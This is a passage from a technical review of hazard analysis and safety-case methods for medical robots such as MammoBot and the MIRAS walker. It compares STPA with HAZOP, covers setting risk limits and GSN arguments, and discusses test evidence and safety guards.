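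The two studies aren't fully independent. The MammoBot study cites the dressing study, and several of its initial requirements closely resemble those in the dressing study, including a response to commands within one second and a "safety executive" function. So their similar results offer limited reassurance that another team would reach the same conclusions.

### Whether STPA finds more than guide words

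Leveson and John Thomas wrote the standard handbook on STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports their claim that STPA takes less time and fewer resources than older methods and finds more causal scenarios. The MammoBot and dressing papers both repeat a common view that STPA covers the causes that traditional techniques find, and others.

The claim that STPA improves on other techniques is easiest to defend for those that look mainly for broken parts, such as fault trees. HAZOP and SHARD analysts already ask about timing, order and commands that should not have been given, so STPA has less room to improve on those techniques.

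Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues tested this more directly in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023). At VTT, a Finnish research centre, three researchers used STPA and two others used HAZOP on the same design for driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port. The vehicles would share the roads with pedestrians and ordinary lorries. The two analyses took a similar amount of time and identified mostly similar scenarios. Both methods worked well for commands that were late or in the wrong order.

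STPA had an advantage where the system does exactly what its designers intended and still causes harm. A HAZOP analyst looks for deviations from the design, so they can miss a fault in the design itself. Suppose MammoBot raises a patient's arm to the planned height, at the planned speed and time, but her stiff shoulder can't move that far. None of SHARD's guide words applies, because the robot has followed the workflow. An STPA analyst would ask when the command to raise the arm is unsafe, and an obvious answer is when the patient's shoulder can't move that far.

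The port study has weaknesses as a test. It compared the researchers' impressions of the results rather than the number of hazards. The teams exchanged some ideas while defining the system, and only one member of the STPA team had used the method before. The system also didn't involve patients. Still, the study is better evidence than the MammoBot and dressing studies because two teams analysed the same system separately, whereas in those studies each method was used for a different purpose.

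Guiochet, who developed HAZOP-UML, argues instead that STPA doesn't model scenarios, and that its treatment of users as "controllers" is unclear when describing how people and robots interact. STPA's fourth step does produce scenarios, but these explain how a command could become unsafe. Guiochet means a description of the task from beginning to end, like the sequence diagrams he uses. STPA's control structure doesn't provide this, because it shows that the radiographer can trigger the X-ray and release the patient, but not which should come first.

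This criticism is fair, but a team can address it by using both kinds of diagram. The MammoBot and dressing studies did something similar by attaching unsafe actions to the steps of a workflow.

The word "controller" fits some people better than others. A surgeon who operates a telesurgery robot from a console is a controller in the ordinary sense, and so is the radiographer in the mammography room. Alemzadeh and colleagues applied STPA to a telesurgery robot in 2015, an example that Guiochet cites. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* recommends including human operators in the control structure because this helps engineers identify the training and feedback the operators need.

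The description suits patients less well. A patient controls MammoBot when she says "stop", but for most of the session it is moving her. The STPA table lists involuntary movement as an unsafe control action, although a muscle spasm isn't a command. An analyst who takes the term literally might look for better instructions or feedback, which won't prevent a spasm. It would be more natural to treat the spasm as a disturbance that the robot has to withstand, as an aircraft's autopilot does a gust.

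More recently, Hindmarsh and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the radiotherapy studies they reviewed used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists how each step could fail and scores every failure. Only about a tenth used STPA. They concluded that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can lead teams to identify different causes and remedies, but the studies overlapped too little for them to compare results.

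One study in the review (Pawlicki et al., 2016) used both methods on the same type of treatment and found 132 failure modes, 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. These counts don't show that STPA found more, because a single unsafe control action can have many causes and each counts as a separate scenario.

STPA can produce so many scenarios that they become a burden. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* notes that each command often leads to all four kinds of unsafe control action, and that the analyst then considers four types of scenario for each one. Ten commands could lead to 40 unsafe control actions and 160 combinations. STPA may also take time to learn. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) reported in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* that real examples and practical guidance were still hard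 to find.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes the UML modelling in HAZOP-UML as demanding. A team that already has a workflow diagram can begin with guide words and reserve STPA for the commands that could do the most damage. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* similarly applies HAZOP and then STPA to a driverless bus.

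### Distress, dignity and other non-physical harm

During the X-ray, a woman sits undressed to the waist between two machines that hold her arms, while the staff stand away from her. Even if she is not physically harmed, she may find this so distressing that she never returns for screening.

The MammoBot analysis has only one level for non-physical harm, "annoyance", which covers both mild anxiety and a slow start-up. One deviation at this level is deciding only after the patient has gone home that an image needs repeating. The hospital then has to call her back, and she might fear that it has found cancer. If she uses a wheelchair, she may also have to arrange transport and a carer again.

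Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that the category is too narrow. They describe a range from mild annoyance to deep distress, as well as harm to privacy, autonomy and dignity, and note that small irritations can build up over a session. They plan to develop a fuller scale with patients and clinicians.

STPA can cover such harm unchanged, because the analyst chooses the losses at the start. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which used STPA on a form of radiotherapy, lists "Mental distress to patients or staff" as a hazard alongside physical injury.

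Guide words can also help find ethical hazards. In EHAZOP, Menon and colleagues compared what a robot does with what its user expects. In one function they examined, a robot watches a person's face, decides that they look lonely and offers to call a relative. The guide word "more" led them to imagine a robot that misjudges how its user feels, and a user who trusts it enough to start doubting their own feelings. They called this hazard "erosion of confidence" and noted that BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics, didn't specifically identify it.

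The five participants in that first trial were the paper's own authors. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) added a workshop with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17. They also asked writers to try a related method for describing a robot in plain language, so that people without technical training can take part in the analysis. The workshop brought in people from outside the research team, but teenagers aren't the most likely to need help with medication or exercise.

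The same approach could work for MammoBot. A patient may expect the thermal cameras only to check her posture, but the system is also required to log each session and keep a profile of her preferences or earlier sessions. Applying "more" to those records raises the possibility that the hospital keeps more about her body than she agreed to. Applying it to the time she spends in the robot's arms with no one beside her suggests that she might expect a few seconds and begin to panic after a minute. She might need a radiographer to keep talking to her throughout, because force limits and interlocks can't reassure her.

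## Setting the acceptable risk and turning hazards into an argument

A team has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it can argue that its measures against the hazards are enough. It states that decision in the top claim of the safety case, and the claim's wording largely determines what the team must prove.

### Three forms of top claim

A maker can claim that each risk is below a fixed limit. *Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives an example in which a catastrophic hazard may occur with a probability of at most one in a million per year. Anyone can compare a risk with such a limit, but the maker has to estimate the risk first, and showing that a risk is very small takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the limit for a walker is one total power loss every ten years on average, and that these shutdowns happen at random. If its only evidence came from running the robots, the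 maker would need about 30 robot-years without a shutdown to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit.

The maker can instead claim that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Kelly and McDermid divide hazards into those with intolerable, tolerable and negligible risks. The maker must eliminate each intolerable risk or reduce it to a tolerable or negligible level. For each tolerable risk, it must show that the hazard comes with some benefit, that it has taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would cost disproportionately more. To show the last point, the maker needs a record of the measures it rejected and what they would have cost. In the EU, a notified body might not accept cost as a reason for rejecting a measure, because the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible.

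A third option is to claim that the robot is no worse than current care. This suits a new machine because patients who have trouble walking already risk falling, and the maker doesn't have to defend an absolute figure. But the maker needs to know how safe current care is and choose the right comparison. MIRAS was compared with an ordinary walker, although it was also meant for people who can't get out of an armchair alone. An ordinary walker doesn't lift anyone, so current care for those patients is help from a carer. Some of the women MammoBot is meant to help may currently get no mammogram at all, so they avoid the risk of bruising but miss the chance to have a tumour found.

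The MIRAS team defined acceptable risk using frequency limits for its clinical trial and a comparison with an ordinary walker for the unsupervised robot it hoped would follow.

### How doctors from three hospitals set the limits for MIRAS

The team took its severity scale from existing standards and added loss of trust in the robot. Do Hoang reports that doctors from the three partner hospitals agreed on the levels fairly easily.

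| Severity | Harm | Examples in unsupervised use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | The patient dies | The robot causes a fall (HN6); the patient falls from the seat (HN15) |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | The robot shuts down completely (HN3); it traps a limb (HN8) |
| Important | An injury that needs professional care, or one that makes the patient lose trust in the robot | The robot hits the patient (HN9); it raises too many false alarms (HN16) |
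| Minor | A temporary injury that needs no professional care, or one that makes medical staff lose trust in the robot | Poor posture (HN1); the robot gets in the way of medical staff (HN11) |
| Negligible | Temporary nuisance or discomfort | None |

The doctors answered on the patients' behalf because, as Do Hoang explains, many of the intended users had conditions, such as Alzheimer's disease, too severe for them to give feedback on the scale. Relatives or people with milder difficulties might have judged some harms differently, especially the loss of trust.

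Frequency was harder to agree on. The team asked each hospital how often each hazard could occur before its risk stopped being acceptable or tolerable. A risk was "acceptable" if it needed no further reduction, "tolerable" if costs prevented further reduction but the benefit justified the risk, and "unacceptable" if the benefit could not justify it.

The answers sometimes differed, and it took several rounds to agree on a common scale with seven frequency levels. The doctors used it, for example, to judge a total shutdown (HN3).

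| Frequency level | Rate | Total shutdown (HN3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improbable | Less than once in 100 years | Acceptable |
| Rare | Once in 100 years | Tolerable |
| Unlikely | Once in 10 years | Tolerable |
| Infrequent | Once a year | Unacceptable |
| Moderately frequent | Once in 6 months | Unacceptable |
| Frequent | Once a month | Unacceptable |
| Very frequent | Once a week | Unacceptable |

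An engineer designing to these limits would also have to decide how to classify rates that fall between the levels. Most of the levels are single rates, so a shutdown once in three years falls between "unlikely" and "infrequent", and only one of those is tolerable. The engineer would also have to decide how to treat several robots together, because the limits apply to one robot. A ward with ten walkers, each shutting down once in ten years, would see about one shutdown a year. Do Hoang notes that a fleet would need its own assessment.

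The assumed amount of use is also unclear. The thesis gives it as two hours a week, seven days a week, which should probably read two hours a day. This matters because engineers usually work with failures per hour. The later safety argument allows one uncorrected loss of balance per 10,000 hours of use, which is about once in 14 years at two hours a day or once in 96 years at two hours a week.

Do Hoang also used severity to decide how rigorously the software should be developed. She matched "catastrophic" with class C of the medical software standard IEC 62304 and "critical" with class B. The class B match looks too lenient, because "critical" includes life-threatening injury, which belongs in class C.

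### A clinical trial with staff beside the patient

The robot in the clinical trial had only some of the planned functions. It could help a patient stand up and walk, and staff could position it by hand and adjust it for each patient. A health professional stayed with the patient throughout, ready to step in if the patient lost balance. A technician held a remote emergency stop that cut power to the motors in the base and arms.

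The team reassessed the hazards under these conditions. It lowered the severity of HN6, a fall caused by the robot, from catastrophic to minor because staff were expected to intervene. The risk then became tolerable at an estimated frequency of once in six months. The team estimated that a total shutdown would happen once a year. The doctors had ruled out that rate for unsupervised use, but the team rated the effect as negligible with staff present. It dropped other hazards, such as a fall from the seat, because they didn't apply to the trial.

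This assessment was part of the basis for an application to AFSSAPS, the French agency that authorised clinical trials of health products at the time. The agency accepted the application, and the hospitals carried out the trial.

The new rating for HN6 depends on somebody catching the patient. Suppose the robot makes patients lose their balance twice a year and staff miss one in 20 of them. That leaves one fall in ten years, which could be as serious as any other fall. It would have been clearer to keep the severity at catastrophic and estimate how often staff would fail to catch someone. A safety case for the trial would then need a claim, supported by evidence, that one person can support a falling patient of a given weight.

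The emergency stop needs similar attention because cutting power to the arms halfway through a lift could leave the patient in much the same position as a total shutdown would. Pressing the technician's button therefore protects the patient only if the health professional is already holding them.

### Why the unsupervised robot needed an argument

The team couldn't use the same method for a robot that patients would use without constant supervision. Because nobody would be there to catch them, judging whether each risk was acceptable required an accurate estimate of its frequency. But some parts of the robot didn't exist yet, there were no data on how often patients would fall or lose their balance, and the team saw no way to estimate failure rates for its own software.

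Do Hoang therefore built a safety argument that specified what evidence a complete version of the robot would need. The project ended before anyone built that version, so many of the tests and fault trees named in the argument were never done, and the argument is best read as a plan for a safety case.

The argument still needed numbers. Several of its claims are that a failure rate is acceptable, and in four places the limit is written as "???". The question marks at least make clear which limits the team still had to set.

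### Six steps from a claim to its evidence

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a standard method for building an argument from the top down, which Kelly developed in the 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) explains the method using the example of a fictional factory press.

1. **Identify the goal.** The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant.
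2. **Define its terms.** The author adds contexts that identify the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" can stay undefined here, because the argument below will explain what it means.
3. **Choose a strategy.** The author decides to address every identified operating hazard and, separately, to show compliance with the applicable standards.
4. **Define the basis of the strategy.** The hazard list and the list of standards become contexts, and the author adds any assumptions or justifications that the strategy needs.
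5. **Carry out the strategy.** Each hazard and each standard gets its own goal, such as dealing with the hazard of an operator's hands being caught in the drive machinery. The author then returns to step 1 for each new goal.
6. **Identify the solution.** When a goal is simple enough for evidence to support it directly, the author cites that evidence. For the claim that the press design gives adequate protection, this is an inspection report.

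The working group compares a strategy to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. A strategy helps a reader follow and check the reasoning, but the goals make up the argument. The group also recommends citing the relevant part of a document where possible, so that the reader doesn't have to search a whole report for it.

### The hazard avoidance pattern

Authors can also start from a pattern, which is an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. The hazard avoidance pattern sets out the familiar hazard-by-hazard argument in GSN, with one goal for each hazard under a single strategy. Every goal has to be true, so one weak branch undermines the top claim.

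The ALARP argument is a more detailed version of this pattern in which what the author must prove about a hazard depends on the size of its risk. The basic pattern uses the same form of goal for a trapped finger and a fatal fall.

Kelly and McDermid wanted patterns to replace the habit of copying text from old safety cases. A copied argument may depend on conditions that no longer hold, and any mistake in it spreads to the next project. They recommend publishing each pattern with an explanation of when and when not to use it. SCSC keeps an online catalogue of patterns and says that some need updating to match the latest version of GSN but that their approach is still usable.

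### Moving a hazard table into GSN

A row of a hazard table contains most of what an author needs for one branch of the argument. The table below uses the MIRAS battery row from earlier, in which the robot has too little charge when it starts to lift a patient. The wording and figures in the last column are invented.

| In the hazard analysis | In GSN | For the battery row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Goal, with the full hazard list as context for the strategy above it | "The risk of the robot causing a fall is acceptable" |
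| Severity | Context that sets the limit, with a justification for choosing it | "Catastrophic on the hospitals' scale" |
| Deviation or cause | Lower goal | "Low charge does not cause a fall during a lift" |
| Assumption | Assumption, until somebody confirms it | "No patient weighs more than 120 kilograms" |
| Recommendation | Goal stating a requirement that the robot meets | "The robot refuses to lift with less than 8 watt-hours of charge" |
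| Test result | Solution, under a goal stating what the test showed | Low-charge test report |

Severity has no GSN element of its own. If the author leaves severity out, the reader can't tell whether a given failure rate is good enough. An assumption may move to a different place in the diagram. For example, once the hospital agrees to weigh every patient, the weight limit becomes part of the context, and the claim that staff check patients against it needs evidence.

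A recommendation needs the most rewriting because it is an instruction, while a goal must be a statement that is true or false. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, divide the claim about each countermeasure into three: the team has identified the right requirements, the design change implements them, and somebody has verified the result. Saying "we installed a sensor" is therefore not enough. When 18 master's students tried an early version on three example systems, four of their six groups could apply it directly to their own analyses. This is modest evidence that the structure can be taught, though the students did not have to convince a regulator.

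In MIRAS, people had to turn the tables into an argument by hand. *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions* describes the hazard analysis output as "injected" into a GSN argument, but Do Hoang says the two activities were independent. She suggests generating part of the argument from the hazards and deviations in future, which would also make it easier to trace a claim back to its table row.

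### The MIRAS argument

The top claim, G1, is that the MIRAS robot is at least as safe as an ordinary walker. Two claims support it. G1.1 is that the new risks the robot introduces are acceptable, and G1.2 is that the risks already present with an ordinary walker are lower or unchanged.

G1.1 has twelve subgoals. Most concern one hazard each, such as a trapped limb, a total shutdown or a fall from the seat. G4 is the claim that the team has dealt with HN6, described in that goal as a fall caused by the robot's movement. Another goal covers ordinary machine hazards by citing the EU's 1998 machinery directive, which the 2006 directive had already replaced.

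G1.2 has three goals. The first is that a detection system handles poor posture, falls and physiological problems by raising an alarm and stopping the robot. The second is that the robot's mechanism for correcting a loss of balance is good enough. The third is that the robot doesn't add to the falls that would happen with any walker.

This split usefully separates harm caused by the robot from harm the patient already faced, but G1 doesn't follow from the two claims beneath it. Suppose a patient falls twice a year with an ordinary walker. With the robot, those falls continue at the same rate, so G1.2 is true. The robot also causes one extra fall in 20 years, which the hospital considers acceptable, so G1.1 is true. The patient now falls 2.05 times a year and is slightly less safe than before.

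The team could repair this by claiming that the robot reduces existing risks by at least as much as it adds new ones. That would require measuring falls with both kinds of walker, and the lack of such data was one reason for building an argument. Alternatively, the team could drop the comparison and claim that all the risks are acceptable given the benefits. This is easier to support, but it gives less information to a patient choosing between the two walkers.

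### The battery branch

A battery branch under G4 could look like this. The wording and figures are illustrative and don't come from the MIRAS argument.

- Goal: "Low charge does not cause a patient to fall while the robot is helping them stand."
- Context: "The patient is standing up from a chair or bed, and a fall caused by the robot is catastrophic."
- Assumption: "No patient weighs more than 120 kilograms."
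- Strategy: "Argue that the robot never starts a lift it can't finish, and that a power failure during a lift does not drop the patient."
- First lower goal: "The robot refuses to start a lift when the battery gauge shows less than 8 watt-hours."
- Second lower goal: "A gauge reading of 8 watt-hours is enough for the most demanding lift."
- Third lower goal: "If the power fails during a lift, the wheels and handles lock and support the patient until help arrives."

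The second goal needs a calculation. Suppose lifting the heaviest patient takes 2 watt-hours, a patient may need two attempts, and sitting down again takes 1 watt-hour. The total is 5 watt-hours, so if the gauge can read up to 3 too high, the threshold has to be 8. Power measurements would support this goal, and a test with a nearly empty battery would support the first. The third goal has no evidence yet, so the author would mark it with a small hollow diamond.

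A team could follow the original recommendation, Rec2, by calculating the worst-case consumption and displaying the battery time left, but the robot could still start a lift with too little charge. Writing the claim in full shows that the robot also needs to block the lift in that case.

The battery branch doesn't quite fit under G4, which refers to falls caused by the robot's movement, because a robot that runs out of power has stopped moving. G12 covers a total shutdown, but its only supporting claim is that the robot signals every unintended stop, with a regular "heartbeat" signal as evidence. That signal would alert staff, but the G12 branch includes nothing to keep the patient upright until they arrive and doesn't show that shutdowns are as rare as the doctors required. Rewording G4 to cover any fall the robot causes, whether by moving or by stopping, would make room for the battery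 branch.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't fully support a claim. If the team has measured lifts only with patients of up to 100 kilograms, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises the safety case's author to look for better evidence first. If there is none, the author has to weaken the claim and then check every goal above it. The top claim would then apply only to patients of up to 100 kilograms, and the hospital would need to know about that limit.

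### Turning STPA results into GSN

STPA results need more layers, because the analysis moves from accidents to hazards, unsafe control actions, causes and requirements. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani worked out where each result belongs, using a train door controller as their example. The last column below applies their scheme to MammoBot, with invented wording.

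| STPA result | In GSN | For MammoBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses and hazards | Context for the strategy, and a goal for each hazard | "The risk of unnecessary radiation is acceptable" |
| Control structure | Context | A diagram of how the radiographer, software and X-ray machine control one another |
| Unsafe control action | Goal that the team has dealt with it | "An early command from the radiographer does not start the X-ray" |
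| Cause | Goal that the team has addressed it | "The screen never shows an out-of-date reading of 'stable'" |
| Safety requirement | Goal that the system implements it correctly and completely, and that somebody has verified this | "The X-ray stays locked until R24's four conditions hold" |

The scheme links an accident to a testable requirement. In the train example, the accident is a closing door hitting a passenger. One unsafe control action is that the controller fails to open the door when somebody is in the doorway. This could happen because the software has no rule for a person standing in a half-open door, so a requirement specifies one.

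Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani leave their lowest goal, that the system correctly implements the requirement, undeveloped because the evidence for it comes from outside STPA. They also include some difficult steps only as assumptions. One is that verifying the requirements addresses all the causes. Another is that identifying and elaborating the causes deals with the unsafe control action, although finding a cause doesn't remove it. GSN allows an author to leave an assumption unsupported, so a sceptical reader should check these two first.

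The size of the argument is another problem. The door controller had 13 unsafe control actions, plus three safe ones that become unsafe if not followed, and these led to dozens of scenarios and diagrams. MammoBot has 35 unsafe control actions for the people involved, not counting the technical faults that SHARD found. GSN lets one goal support several others, so some branches can share a goal. R24 protects against both a rushed radiographer and a faulty software trigger. The safety case could include it once and connect it to both branches, though a mistake in R24 would then weaken both.

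### Typical faults

#### Claims that repeat the table

The reader learns nothing beyond what is in the hazard table if the writer turns it into an argument by stating "The team has dealt with this risk" for every row and citing the finished measure as evidence. This is the easiest way to write the argument, and each claim sounds reassuring.

In MIRAS, one of the goals supporting the claim about getting in the way of medical staff is that staff can stop the robot quickly. The evidence is that the robot has an emergency stop, but this doesn't show that a nurse can reach it from the far side of the bed. A better goal would set a time limit, such as stopping the robot within three seconds from anywhere beside the patient, and the evidence would be a trial with nurses.

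#### Missing assumptions and hazards

The MIRAS claim about falls, posture and physiological problems has six supporting goals. They cover detecting the problem, raising the alarm and stopping the robot, but not staff coming to help. If the alarm sounded at an empty nurses' station, all six goals would be met and the patient could still be left on the floor. The safety case needs an assumption that staff respond within a stated time, and the hospital has to confirm that this is realistic at night.

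Hazards can also disappear when an author copies them from one list to another. In the hazard analysis, HN10 is a collision with somebody other than the patient. The safety argument groups it with HN9 as a collision between the robot and the patient, and the goal beneath mentions only the patient, so no claim covers a visitor knocked over by the robot. HN13, patient fatigue, has a goal but is missing from the list of new hazards that is supposed to define the scope. Comparing the hazard numbers in the two documents would catch both mistakes in a few minutes.

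#### Hazards that affect each other

The hazard avoidance pattern gives each hazard its own branch, which makes it easy to overlook a measure that reduces one risk and increases another. Kelly and McDermid's pattern for arguing function by function guards against this by requiring the safety case's author to show not only that each function is safe, but also that the functions are independent or that their interactions aren't hazardous. The MIRAS argument has no general claim of this kind about its hazards.

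The argument does address one important interaction. Stopping the robot protects the patient in several branches, but a sudden stop could also make the patient lose balance. The argument therefore requires tests showing that a temporary stop creates no danger, and cites them in two places.

Alarms are a harder case because two claims depend on the detector's sensitivity. One branch claims that the robot detects falls well enough, and another claims that it doesn't raise false alarms too often. Suppose a sensitive setting catches 99 per cent of falls but gives three false alarms a day, while a less sensitive setting gives one a month but catches only 80 per cent of falls. The team could cite a test at the first setting for one claim and a test at the second for the other. Both reports would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the robot can meet both limits at the same setting. To prevent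 this, the team can add a goal above the two branches stating that one setting meets both limits, and cite a test of the setting the hospital will use.

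## Backing the claims with evidence, including for learned components

The walker's safety argument needs dozens of items of evidence, and one of them is a test of the MIRAS alarm at the setting a hospital will use. Even good evidence adds nothing if it is attached to the wrong claim, so the author has to know which claims each kind of evidence can support.

### The evidence under the MIRAS claims

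Most of the evidence that Do Hoang calls for is of the following kinds.

| Evidence | Example for MIRAS | What it can support | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity with a standard | The frame passes the stability tests for ordinary wheeled walkers | The robot avoids dangers that the standard covers | Dangers its writers never considered, such as a frame that moves by itself |
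| Ergonomic choices | The robot's shape prevents a trapped limb | A hazard is absent or milder, whatever the software does | Whether the shape suits every patient's body |
| Protective devices | Staff can disengage the robot and push it aside | A means of protection exists | Whether anyone will use it in time |
| Functional tests | The robot stops when told to in various scenarios | The function works in the conditions tested | Other conditions and rare failures |
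| Fault injection | Engineers disconnect a sensor on purpose | The robot copes with that fault | Faults nobody thought to inject |
| Fault trees | Engineers trace how the posture detector could fail | Which failures of parts combine to cause a hazard, and how often | Causes missing from the tree, and most software errors |
| Disciplined development | Programmers follow a recognised safety standard | Mistakes are less likely | Whether any mistakes remain |

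Do Hoang also distinguishes testing whether a function meets its specification from testing whether it has the desired effect. For example, engineers may show that the wheels lock within a tenth of a second without showing that locked wheels keep a stumbling patient upright.

She makes the same three claims about the detectors for obstacles, poor posture, falls and physiological problems: the design has no faults, the equipment rarely breaks down, and the detector seldom misses a problem or raises a false alarm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a posture detector could score 99 per cent in an accuracy test and still be dangerous if its camera fails once a week.

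The mechanism that corrects a patient's loss of balance may leave at most one loss of balance uncorrected in 10,000 hours, and showing that it meets this limit takes two kinds of evidence. Do Hoang proposes using a Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states such as "working" and "failed", to derive from this limit how often the mechanism may break down and how effective it must be when it works.

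Suppose a patient stumbles 200 times in 10,000 hours. If the mechanism is out of order 0.3 per cent of the time, it misses 0.6 stumbles on average. If it also fails to correct 0.2 per cent of stumbles while working, that adds 0.4, which brings the total to the limit of one. Fault trees and fault injection would support the 0.3 per cent figure, and staged stumbles would support the 0.2 per cent figure.

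Disciplined software development, which appears as evidence 11 times, more than anything else, means using techniques from IEC 61508. This general standard for safety-related electronics and software has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Do Hoang considers SIL 3 the highest reasonable level for MIRAS because the worst outcome is a fall rather than a direct death. This fits poorly with the team's severity scale, which rates a fall caused by the robot as catastrophic because the patient may die. At SIL 3 the standard highly recommends process simulation, in which testers connect the software to a simulated robot and try disturbances that would be dangerous with a patient.

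Careful development can't establish that a detector has no design faults, although it is most often used to support that claim. A weaker but defensible claim is that the team followed the SIL 3 techniques and corrected every fault it found. Careful development is also used to support the claim that detecting a problem always triggers the alarm and stops the robot. Checking every path through that part of the software, by exhaustive testing or formal proof, would be much better evidence that this always happens.

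### Usability studies and clinical trials

The closest thing to a usability study in the MIRAS argument is an item called "patient tests and opinions". It supports the claims that the robot makes no movement likely to cause stress and that using it is no more tiring than using an ordinary walker. Do Hoang accepts that patient tests might be enough for the first claim without the walker standard. That is reasonable, since mechanical tests of a frame can't show whether the robot's movements cause patients stress.

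Usability studies are good at revealing common mistakes. If 15 radiographers try a robot whose screen misleads one user in ten, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79 per cent. If the screen misleads only one user in 100, the chance falls to 14 per cent. A study of this size therefore can't show that a dangerous mistake is rare. People also tend to skip fewer warnings when somebody is watching, and their behaviour in a first session is weak evidence of how they will behave after hundreds.

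The choice of participants matters as much as their number. Stefanakos and colleagues tested MammoBot's supports on a mannequin and on a member of the research team. The arms helped the team member into the mammography positions, which showed that they can guide a person through the movements. But a researcher who can sit up unaided can correct a poor hold without noticing, which a patient with little upper-body strength can't do.

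A clinical trial can show whether real patients benefit and reveal harms that nobody predicted, but it is weak evidence about rare harms. If 20 patients use a walker and none falls, the true proportion who would fall could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Trial results also depend on the conditions of the trial. A health professional stayed beside every patient in the MIRAS trial, so a result of no falls would be evidence about the robot and the professional together. A hospital that wanted to leave patients alone with the walker couldn't rely on that result.

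### How many procedures a test needs

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its robot has a harmful failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 procedures. It plans to run the robot until it has completed enough procedures without a harmful failure to support that claim.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. The chance of getting through one procedure safely is 0.9999, and the chance of getting through *n* independent procedures safely is 0.9999^*n*. The manufacturer needs a run so long that a robot this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

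0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To claim with 95% confidence that harmful failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 procedures, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 procedures without one. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the claimed rate. If one harmful failure occurs during the run, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 procedures in total to make the same claim.

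A clinic that performs 500 procedures a year would take 60 years to reach 30,000. Twenty such clinics could do it in three years, but if the injury rate were the one the manufacturer hopes to rule out, an average of three patients would be injured during that time.

The calculation also assumes that the procedures resemble future use, that somebody notices every harmful failure and that the robot doesn't change. Lifting the same mannequin 30,000 times tests the motors well but hardly tests how the robot responds to different patients. After a software update, the manufacturer has to start again or show that the change can't affect the result. A simulator could run 30,000 procedures overnight, but the manufacturer would need evidence that the simulated patients behave like real ones.

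Direct testing can't fill this gap before the robot goes on sale, so the safety case needs other evidence. One way to get it is to divide the failure into events that are each common enough to test. Suppose the robot harms a patient only if its controller starts a lift at the wrong moment and a separate interlock fails to block it. If each happens in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and independently of the other, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000.

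To be 95 per cent confident of both limits together, the manufacturer can aim for 97.5 per cent confidence in each. That takes 368 sessions in which the controller never starts a lift too soon, and 368 deliberate attempts to lift too soon, all of which the interlock blocks. The total is 736 trials instead of 30,000.

This saving depends on the controller and the interlock failing independently, which has to be shown by analysing the design. If both read the same posture sensor, one fault can make both fail. If such a fault occurred in 1 in 1,000 procedures, the harmful failure could be ten times as common as the claim allows, and 736 trials might well not reveal it. Fault trees can expose shared parts, and fault injection can show what happens when one of them fails.

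### A simple guard around a complex controller

An interlock of this kind is a guard, a simple device or program that monitors for one dangerous condition and forces the robot into a safe state. The controller can then be as complicated as the task requires, because most of the safety argument depends on the guard, which engineers can test and analyse thoroughly.

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, use this approach for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of nuclear waste. The robot steers with the help of a learned image classifier. As a guard, it has a ring of "cat's whiskers" that press switches on contact and cut the power to the propellers. The safety claim about collisions relies on the whiskers. Anderson and Dennis make no such claim for the learned parts because they don't think doing so is feasible yet.

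The whiskers are crude because a robot that detected the wall earlier might have steered away. Anderson and Dennis therefore sketch a second design with a rule-based controller and a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor. Either the classifier or the sensor can trigger evasive action. Engineers could check the rules mathematically, but Anderson and Dennis judged that the software tools for this were not yet mature enough.

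MammoBot's X-ray lock is comparatively easy to justify because blocking an exposure seldom hurts anyone. A guard on the arms is harder to justify because it has to stop the arms without dropping the patient.

Suppose a team adds a pressure mat to the chair. If the patient's weight shifts too far to one side, a small circuit locks the arms in place. The safety argument then needs evidence for several claims about the guard:

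- "The mat detects a leaning patient before she starts to fall." The team has to measure how people like the intended patients lose their balance.
- "The arms lock quickly enough." If the sensor, circuit and brakes take 0.2 seconds in total and the arms move at 150 millimetres per second, they travel up to 30 millimetres before stopping.
- "Locked arms support the patient until staff arrive." This needs tests with a realistic load, and a limit on how long staff may take.
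- "The guard shares no sensor, software or power supply with the controller." The evidence is an analysis of the design.
- "The guard works whenever the robot needs it." The evidence includes fault injection and the forced trials described above.
- "Nobody can use the robot with the guard switched off." Testers should try the overrides that staff will have.

Anderson and Dennis still require a modest claim that the controller won't trigger the guard too often, because frequent use wears out the guard's parts and tempts operators to disable it. In the clinic, a mat that locks the arms whenever a patient shifts in her seat would also prolong the examination and tire her.

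### From a hazard to a requirement on a learned model

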